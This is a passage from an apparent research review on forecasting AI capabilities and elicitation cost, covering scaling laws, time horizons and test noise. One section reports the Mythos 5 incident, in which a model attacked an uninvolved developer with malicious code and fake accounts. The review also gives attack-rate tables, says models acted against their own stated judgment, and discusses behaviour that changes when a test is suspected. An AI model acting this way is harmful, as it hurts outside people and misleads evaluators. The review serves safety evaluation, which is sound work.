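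They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when a new model replaced it, although changes to the system prompt explain some of the weekly variation. A forecaster who fits a trend to one measurement per release could easily mistake such variation for progress.

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It therefore covers common misbehavior, and OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for rare, severe misbehavior. A developer could combine the two approaches by estimating elicitation probabilities for the replayed conversations and fitting Jones and colleagues' line to the highest ones. This would also reduce the mismatch between test and deployment queries.

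OpenAI's later reports found more misaligned behavior in two new models and less in a third. In a simulation of its employees' coding work, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. GPT-5.6 then had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks and categories may differ between these reports, so the results don't form a single series.

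### AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and the model attacked a real software developer who had no connection to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs. At that rate, a test of only five runs would have had about a one-in-three chance of showing no such actions.

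Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation. They resumed the task just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, for instance that the developer was a real person. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. Most of the other models tested showed a similar mismatch between what they said and what they did. This casts doubt on forecasts based on multiple-choice questions, including those of Jones and colleagues, who caution that such answers may not reflect behavior on more open-ended prompts.

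To find out how common the behavior was, the AISI researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
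| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Among the Claude models, the rate fell from 60% to zero within a few months. But the later models were much more likely than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, to mention in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. In a simulation of a separate incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but still at concerning rates.

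Suppose two versions of a model each attack in 10% of runs when they don't suspect a test, and never attack when they do. If the old version never suspects a test and the new one suspects a test in 90% of test runs, the measured attack rate falls from 10% to 1%. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, both versions would attack equally often.

A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Sol, Astra and the later Claude models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero was therefore weak evidence of restraint, and the more capable Sol and Astra had higher rates. A developer that records why a model stopped, as AISI did, can tell which rates of zero are likely to rise as its models improve.

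Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might have behaved differently if they had seemed real. Even so, AISI found that the behavior rose sharply from Sol to Astra in hacking exercises, while OpenAI found that it fell by half in simulated everyday work. Both may be correct, since a model can become more careful in routine coding and more aggressive when told to break into a system.

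## How well have forecasts from earlier or smaller models held up?

Jones and colleagues forecast what one model would do when many more people used it, but a developer that wants warning of a capability threshold has to forecast a model it hasn't trained yet. Researchers have a good record of forecasting such a model's training loss, which measures how well it predicts text. They have forecast what models can do less accurately, and several of their estimates of progress were too low.

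### Scaling laws for training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Researchers calculate its loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next and averaging the results, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A lower loss means better predictions. For example, a model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% would have a loss of (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.

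A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the resources that go into training. The simplest version uses only training compute, C:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers choose E, a and b to fit the measured losses of a series of small models. On the fitted curve, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above E by the same percentage, so a developer can extend the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

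In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found trends of this kind, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formula set no lower limit on loss, and its exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%.

The curves fitted well, but some of the advice that followed from them was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of training tokens:

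L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its scaling result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The paper's formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Although this difference is small, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60% for Gopher.

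A scaling law also applies only to one way of training, and developers keep finding better ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Over that period, better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and better designs as much as using 3.7 times the compute. A curve fitted to models from 2019 would miss both gains.

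OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

For the programming forecast, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate over the problems. This in effect forecast the logarithm of the number of attempts per success, which is one part of elicitation cost, and it followed a predictable curve. But OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, and the method requires every model in the series to solve each problem at least occasionally, so it would not work for a dangerous task that no current model can do.

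### The dispute over emergent abilities

Loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On short arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

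Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit unless every digit is right. When the three gave partial credit for each correct digit, the scores improved smoothly. They also found that small models got some sums entirely right, but too rarely for a short test to detect. In a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

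One reply is that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. An attacker gains nothing from an exploit that is 90% correct, and a developer cares about when the whole attack starts to work. Also, partial credit helps forecasting only if someone knows in advance which partial score will lead to full success.

Multiple-choice results are also hard to forecast because a model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and one wrong option 35%. If the correct option rises to 34% in the next model, the answer changes only if the wrong option falls below 34%. A forecaster who can predict only the probability of the correct option therefore can't tell when later models will start choosing it.

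The expected number of attempts per success avoids part of this dispute. It counts only complete successes, as an attacker would, but it can change a lot while the success rate still looks like zero.

### A task with 50 steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability q. It completes the whole task with probability q^50 and needs 1/q^50 attempts per success on average:

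| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task | Expected attempts per success | Logarithm (base 10) of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 70,000 | 4.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The number of attempts needed fell about 360-fold between the first two rows and 15-fold between the next two, long before the apparent jump in the success rate between the last two rows. A developer that tracked this number would have seen the model approaching the ability while its success rate was still below 1%.

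The logarithm of the expected number of attempts falls gradually, but not in a straight line. When the error rate per step is small, halving it roughly halves the logarithm, so the expected number of attempts falls to about its square root. For example, reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% reduces the attempts from 194 to 13, and the square root of 194 is about 14. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two rows would predict about half an attempt per success for the third, which is impossible. The score that Jones and colleagues used for elicitation probabilities, −log(−log p), would suit a straight-line forecast better because it would rise by about the same amount each time the error rate halved.

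The example assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. Real agents can notice and correct a mistake, which makes success more likely than q^50. They can also misunderstand a task at the start and get everything after that wrong. If the steps differ in difficulty, the number of attempts needed can depend mostly on the hardest one. If the chance of success is 0.99 on each of 49 steps and 0.001 on the other, a success takes about 1,640 attempts on average. Making the 49 easier steps perfect would only reduce that to 1,000. The number of attempts would stay almost flat until a model mastered the hard step, so it would give no early warning.

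The measure also needs some successes. At q = 0.80, a tester would almost certainly see none in 100 attempts, and even at q = 0.90 the chance of seeing at least one is only 40%. Counting the steps completed before the first mistake gives information sooner. The average is 4 at q = 0.80 and 9 at q = 0.90, a difference a tester could detect with a few dozen attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes a similar measure, the average number of steps that models complete in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

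### Using fine-tuning to see an ability early

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found another way to forecast performance on a task that current models cannot do. They trained small models further on examples of the task, and the ability appeared in models too weak to show it from a few examples in a prompt. With more training examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

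The researchers repeated this with different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the point at which the ability emerged. They then extended the curve to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict how capable a model would have to be to do the task without further training. They tested the method on four benchmarks covering exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. In some cases, they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

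The work by Snell and colleagues is the most direct support so far for using elicitation cost as a leading indicator. They used the relationship between model strength and the amount of fine-tuning data needed, which is a form of elicitation cost, to forecast when that amount would become negligible. Their work also puts into practice AISI's suggestion that thorough elicitation today can preview the next model.

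The warning would be short, because a fourfold increase takes about eight months at the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example. A fourfold increase was also Anthropic's former trigger for a full assessment. The method also needs a good set of training examples, which a developer may not have for a dangerous task and may not want to create. Nobody appears to have shown that it works for long agent tasks such as hacking a network.

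### Forecasts of agent benchmarks for 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* and made forecasts that we can now check. Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the main pattern in a model's results across several benchmarks or its Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to another model's.

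They tested the methods on 38 existing models by backtesting, which means fitting a method to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. When they forecast the best models' scores, the typical errors were:

| Forecast made through | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| No general measure | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
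| Main pattern across benchmarks | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The two best methods started from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date captures both growing compute and better algorithms, which compute alone leaves out. These errors were calculated from only a few leading models, and the backtests used question-and-answer benchmarks instead of agent tasks.

The researchers chose the method based on release dates and Elo ratings because the data it needed were public for almost all leading models. They used it to forecast results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, at two levels of elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models in a simple harness with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 62.2%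 of the problems in the best public harness, compared with about 33% in the simple one.

For January 2026, they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the best results at the start of the year. The high forecast was about six points too high, within the error that the backtests suggested. In a minimal harness that the benchmark's makers use to compare models, Opus 4.5 solved about 74%, which was 20 points above the low forecast.

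The harnesses differed, and newer models reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for such reasoning. Even so, the gap between simple and thorough elicitation seems to have shrunk from about 29 points to about 7. The forecasters were roughly right about what experts could get from the best models but greatly underestimated what people would get with little effort. For dangerous capabilities, the same error would mean underestimating how many people could use them.

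SWE-bench scores can also overstate useful ability. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as general ability rises. The assumption matters most when successes are rare, because different curves can then fit the same data and give different forecasts. For example, if one model succeeds 0.5% of the time and its successor 7.7%, and general ability rises by the same amount again, the S-shaped curve predicts that the third model will succeed 57% of the time. But the first two results also fit a 50-step task on which the error rate per step halved from 10% to 5%. If it halves again, the predicted success rate is 28%, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which forecast is right.

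### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI tracks progress in hacking with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. AISI uses a success rate of 80%. It timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

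A developer that had planned around either trend would have been unprepared. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Yet less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI describes its curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction, but a safety team with no better method would probably have extrapolated from it.

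Leaving out any single model moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This kind of check can show whether the past trend is stable, but not whether the next model will follow it. AISI could not tell whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

All of these results come from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens per task, far less than the up to 100 million AISI allows in its simulated network attacks. Even at 100 million, AISI finds that performance would probably keep improving with more tokens. Recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the cap probably understates their abilities more than those of older models, and the true doubling time may be shorter than measured. But without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks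 take eight hours or more.

Elicitation cost could remain a useful measure for longer than success rate on the same tasks. If two models both solve every task, their success rates are the same, but the newer one may use a tenth of the tokens. That would show that it was more efficient, though not how much harder a task it could do.

AISI also found that an ability can change between releases. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A developer that tests only once per model generation could miss such a change.

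### Why several trends steepened

Other series have also sped up. METR originally estimated that the time horizon for software tasks doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, which raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to about 10-fold.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar change to April 2024, when the best score on an index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast. It came at about the same time as the first reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. A forecaster who relied on models trained in the older way had no data on what the new methods would add.

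One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no sign of the acceleration. That measure is a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained their models for such tight limits. Test conditions can therefore affect both the measured level of an ability and the measured speed of progress.

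### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of their training. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, another name for the average that Raschka explains.

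According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

These small differences in loss compound over many tokens, as errors do over the steps of the 50-step task. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct 50-token continuation about 1,800 times as likely (e^(0.15 × 50)). We can't convert this figure directly into a success rate because many tasks have more than one correct answer.

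METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five to six months at the newer rate and roughly three years at the older one.

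The acceleration is surprising because, under a scaling law, loss falls by less each year if compute grows by a constant factor and nothing else changes. A steeper fall requires faster growth in compute, better methods or better data.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rapid fall may end once OpenAI has caught up. Alternatively, AI may now be speeding up the research itself, in which case the fall could continue. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A straight line fitted to models spanning less than a year can't distinguish between these explanations.

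The shape of the record may also be partly an artifact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries about an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

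### What loss fails to predict

Pretraining loss gave little warning of the capabilities that appeared between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi points out that the loss barely changed between the two models, which came almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in that period, and in late 2025 GPT-5 found new, profitable flaws in smart contracts.

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument when he published his own company's loss record on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the improvement. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version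 of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. A low loss is therefore useful as an alarm, since it suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss is poor evidence that a model is safe.

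Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much of models' progress does not show up in their loss. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) would have continued with no improvement in loss. The estimate was similar whether loss was measured on code or web text. The result may not carry over to closed models, especially if a limit on loss led developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

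### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: loss is hard to compare between developers, it isn't tied to tests that people could act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

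The unknown floor is the E in the scaling law, so the same limit could represent a modest step or a large one. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 9% of the loss above the floor if E were 0.10, and about 23% if E were 0.50.

Larsen and colleagues still support limits on loss as part of a larger agreement. They warn that developers could keep improving their algorithms while a limit was in force. If someone then relaxed or broke the limit, capabilities could rise much faster than before, and forecasts based on the period of restraint would be far too low.

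OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman would require developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it should be or who would check compliance.

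Like OpenAI, Kaplan would use loss only alongside other measures. According to Faisal, Kaplan suggests tracking a capability score for the finished model, the model's ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would reflect gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses. But an overall score can't show how close a model is to a particular dangerous ability, or how much effort an attacker would need to bring it out.

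## How much of a measured fall in cost comes from noise or from the test itself?

The measured cost of eliciting an ability can fall from one model to the next even if the newer model is no better. The testers may have been lucky, or they may have changed the token budget, the harness or the tasks. A developer has to rule out these explanations before treating a fall in cost as a sign that a capability threshold is near.

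### How many successes a comparison needs

Luck matters most when successes are rare. In an invented case modeled on Irregular's encryption challenge, a model succeeds in 3 of 180 attempts that cost $3.81 each, or $229 per success. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.35% to 4.8%, which puts the cost per success between about $80 and $1,100. If testers ran the same model again and happened to get six successes, the cost would appear to have halved. GPT-5's scan of 2,849 smart contracts found two vulnerable ones at a published cost of $1,738 each, and the same calculation gives a range of about $480 to $14,400.

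The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the number of successes. If testers record k₁ successes with the old model and k₂ with the new one, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the cost ratio is about

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

Halving the cost changes its natural logarithm by 0.69. By the usual 95% standard, testers can rule out luck only if the change exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With 16 successes on each model, the standard error is √(1/16 + 1/16) = 0.35, and 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.69, so 16 successes per model are just enough to detect a halving.

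Even then, testers would miss a true halving about half the time, because luck is as likely to make the measured fall smaller as larger. To detect it in four out of five comparisons, they need about 33 successes on each model:

| True fall in cost per success | Successes per model, bare minimum | Successes per model to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 16 | 33 |
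| 90% | 2 | 3 |

The formula gives only rough estimates when there are very few successes, as in the last row. The first row matters because a steady fall of 30% per generation would produce the SCONE-bench result. At $224 per success, 33 successes on the encryption challenge would cost about $7,400 with the old model and $3,700 with a new one that costs half as much per success. On Irregular's longer challenge, at $965 per success with the old model, the same comparison would cost about $48,000 in total.

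### Differences between tasks

The formula leaves out variation in the cost of an attempt and treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed. Real test suites mix tasks that a model almost always solves with tasks it almost never solves. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of an unchanged coding agent on 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so only 35 had mixed results.

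When a developer reruns the same tasks, luck affects the score less than the simple formula suggests, because the formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. The agent scored 19.5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.75 under the formula. But a developer usually wants to know about a whole domain, and a different set of 128 tasks might have been easier or harder. The paper's figures imply that this raises the uncertainty to about 3 points.

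Retrying also helps less than a pooled success rate suggests. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find, trigger and patch real flaws in open-source software. When an agent failed a task and tried again without guidance, it usually failed again. A success rate of 20% can therefore mean that a model reliably solves a fifth of the tasks. An attacker who needs one of the other tasks solved would pay far more than the price of the five attempts that the rate implies.

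Results on other kinds of task vary much more from run to run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) used four tasks, including one on DNA and one on astronomical distances. Repeating the same combination of model and settings accounted for 53.9% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

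Testers can remove some of this variation by giving both models the same tasks and comparing costs task by task, at least for tasks that both models sometimes solve. A hard task then raises both costs, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a fall in cost on one or two tasks is weak evidence about a whole domain.

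### How the token budget changes the result

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint test with Irregular of how much success depends on when testers stop an attempt. Each organization ran part of its private hacking tests on leading models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the models condense their earlier work so that attempts could continue past the context limit.

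Larger token budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular paid under $1 per attempt on easier challenges and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. AISI cautions that the experiment covered only hacking, the samples were too small to measure success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

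The cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. A very small budget ends most attempts before they can succeed, while a very large one allows spending to continue on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several budgets and finding the lowest, since the figure at any other budget overstates what an attacker would have to pay.

Results from Shi and colleagues show the same pattern in dollars. The table gives success rates at four spending caps, along with the highest possible cost per success, which assumes every attempt spends the full cap.

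| Cap per attempt | Claude Opus 4.5, success rate | Claude Opus 4.5, maximum cost per success | Gemini 3 Pro, success rate | Gemini 3 Pro, maximum cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | $250 | 4.7% | $21 |
| $2 | 2.0% | $100 | 11.9% | $17 |
| $5 | 11.0% | $45 | 17.4% | $29 |
| $10 | 19.2% | $52 | 22.6% | $44 |

By this measure, Opus 4.5 is about 12 times as expensive as Gemini 3 Pro with a $1 cap but only 1.2 times as expensive with a $10 cap. If each model gets the cap at which it is cheapest, Opus 4.5 is 2.7 times as expensive. Claude Opus 4.6, which also has high token prices, completed 37.9% of tasks with a $10 cap and 62.6% without one.

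A small token budget can hide a fall in cost between generations. Suppose that every attempt uses its full budget, and that an old and a new model both succeed in 1% of attempts at 2 million tokens, but at 50 million tokens the old model succeeds in 8% and the new one in 40%. Testers would measure no change in cost per success with the smaller budget, but a fivefold fall with the larger one.

AISI measured this effect by raising the token cap on its own time horizon estimates from 2.5 million to 50 million. With the higher cap, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper, and the frontier time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts them off first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

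In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) found that newer models solved more hacking tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer output tokens. On difficult mathematics and academic questions, newer models solved more tasks, but the tokens used per solved task did not fall significantly. A series that tracks only the tokens in successful attempts, as SCONE-bench does, could therefore miss much of the progress in some domains. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at the same budget, across a wide range of budgets.

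### How the harness changes the result

Early evidence suggested that testers could add little once a developer had trained its model well. In a 2024 study, METR tested agents on 195 moderately easy tasks. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them, and OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 produced a gain of about the same size.

METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two publicly available harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. The agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. AISI later found a budget 100 times as large useful for newer models on harder tasks.

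METR (2026) got a similar result in February when it tested Claude Code and Codex, harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. Neither gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's general-purpose harnesses. Claude Code beat the simpler harness in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. Quadrupling its token budget barely changed the outcome.

Much larger differences appeared on general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses. Excluding attempts affected by a software fault, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks varied by 28 percentage points across harnesses. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured harnesses on these tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on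 the harness. Some of the gap may come from the tools, because the simplest harness gave models a different way to use the web.

Coding results suggest the opposite. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range may be narrower partly because scores have less room to differ when most tasks are already solved.

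Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how good the starting harnesses were. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), models tried to improve harnesses for the kind of tasks that Starace used. Their average gain, on a scale adjusted for the starting score, was 0.310 when they began with a bare outline that solved no tasks and 0.023 when they began with a harness that solved about 60% of them.

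A harness can change the cost a lot even when it barely changes the success rate. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of the tasks in one harness and 97.5% in another, but used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the first and 2.6 million in the second. Testers who switched from the second harness to the first would see the cost halve with no change in the model. GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens in all three harnesses, so testers can't correct for a new harness by applying the same factor to every model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness led consistently across seven models.

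The rule for when to give up also affects the cost. One of the hacking harnesses compared in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) kept restarting failed attempts until it ran out of time. Eight tasks that it never solved accounted for $700 of its $1,023 bill. The paper attributes this to how the researchers set up the test.

### A fixed harness or the best available one

Testers who keep the harness and budget fixed can compare models fairly, but the old setup may understate what a new model can do. Testers who always use the best current methods get closer to a model's true ability, but they can't tell how much of a fall in cost comes from the model and how much from the methods. A developer can get both kinds of information by testing each new model in both setups and rerunning the old model with the new methods. This hypothetical example shows the cost per success:

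| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $1,000 | $500 |
| New model | $400 | $100 |

The total fall is tenfold. Switching from the old model to the new one cuts the cost 2.5-fold in the old harness and fivefold in the new harness. Without the $500 figure for the old model in the new harness, the developer would attribute a 2.5-fold fall to the model and a fourfold fall to the harness. It would miss that the new harness only halves the cost for the old model, and so helps the new model more.

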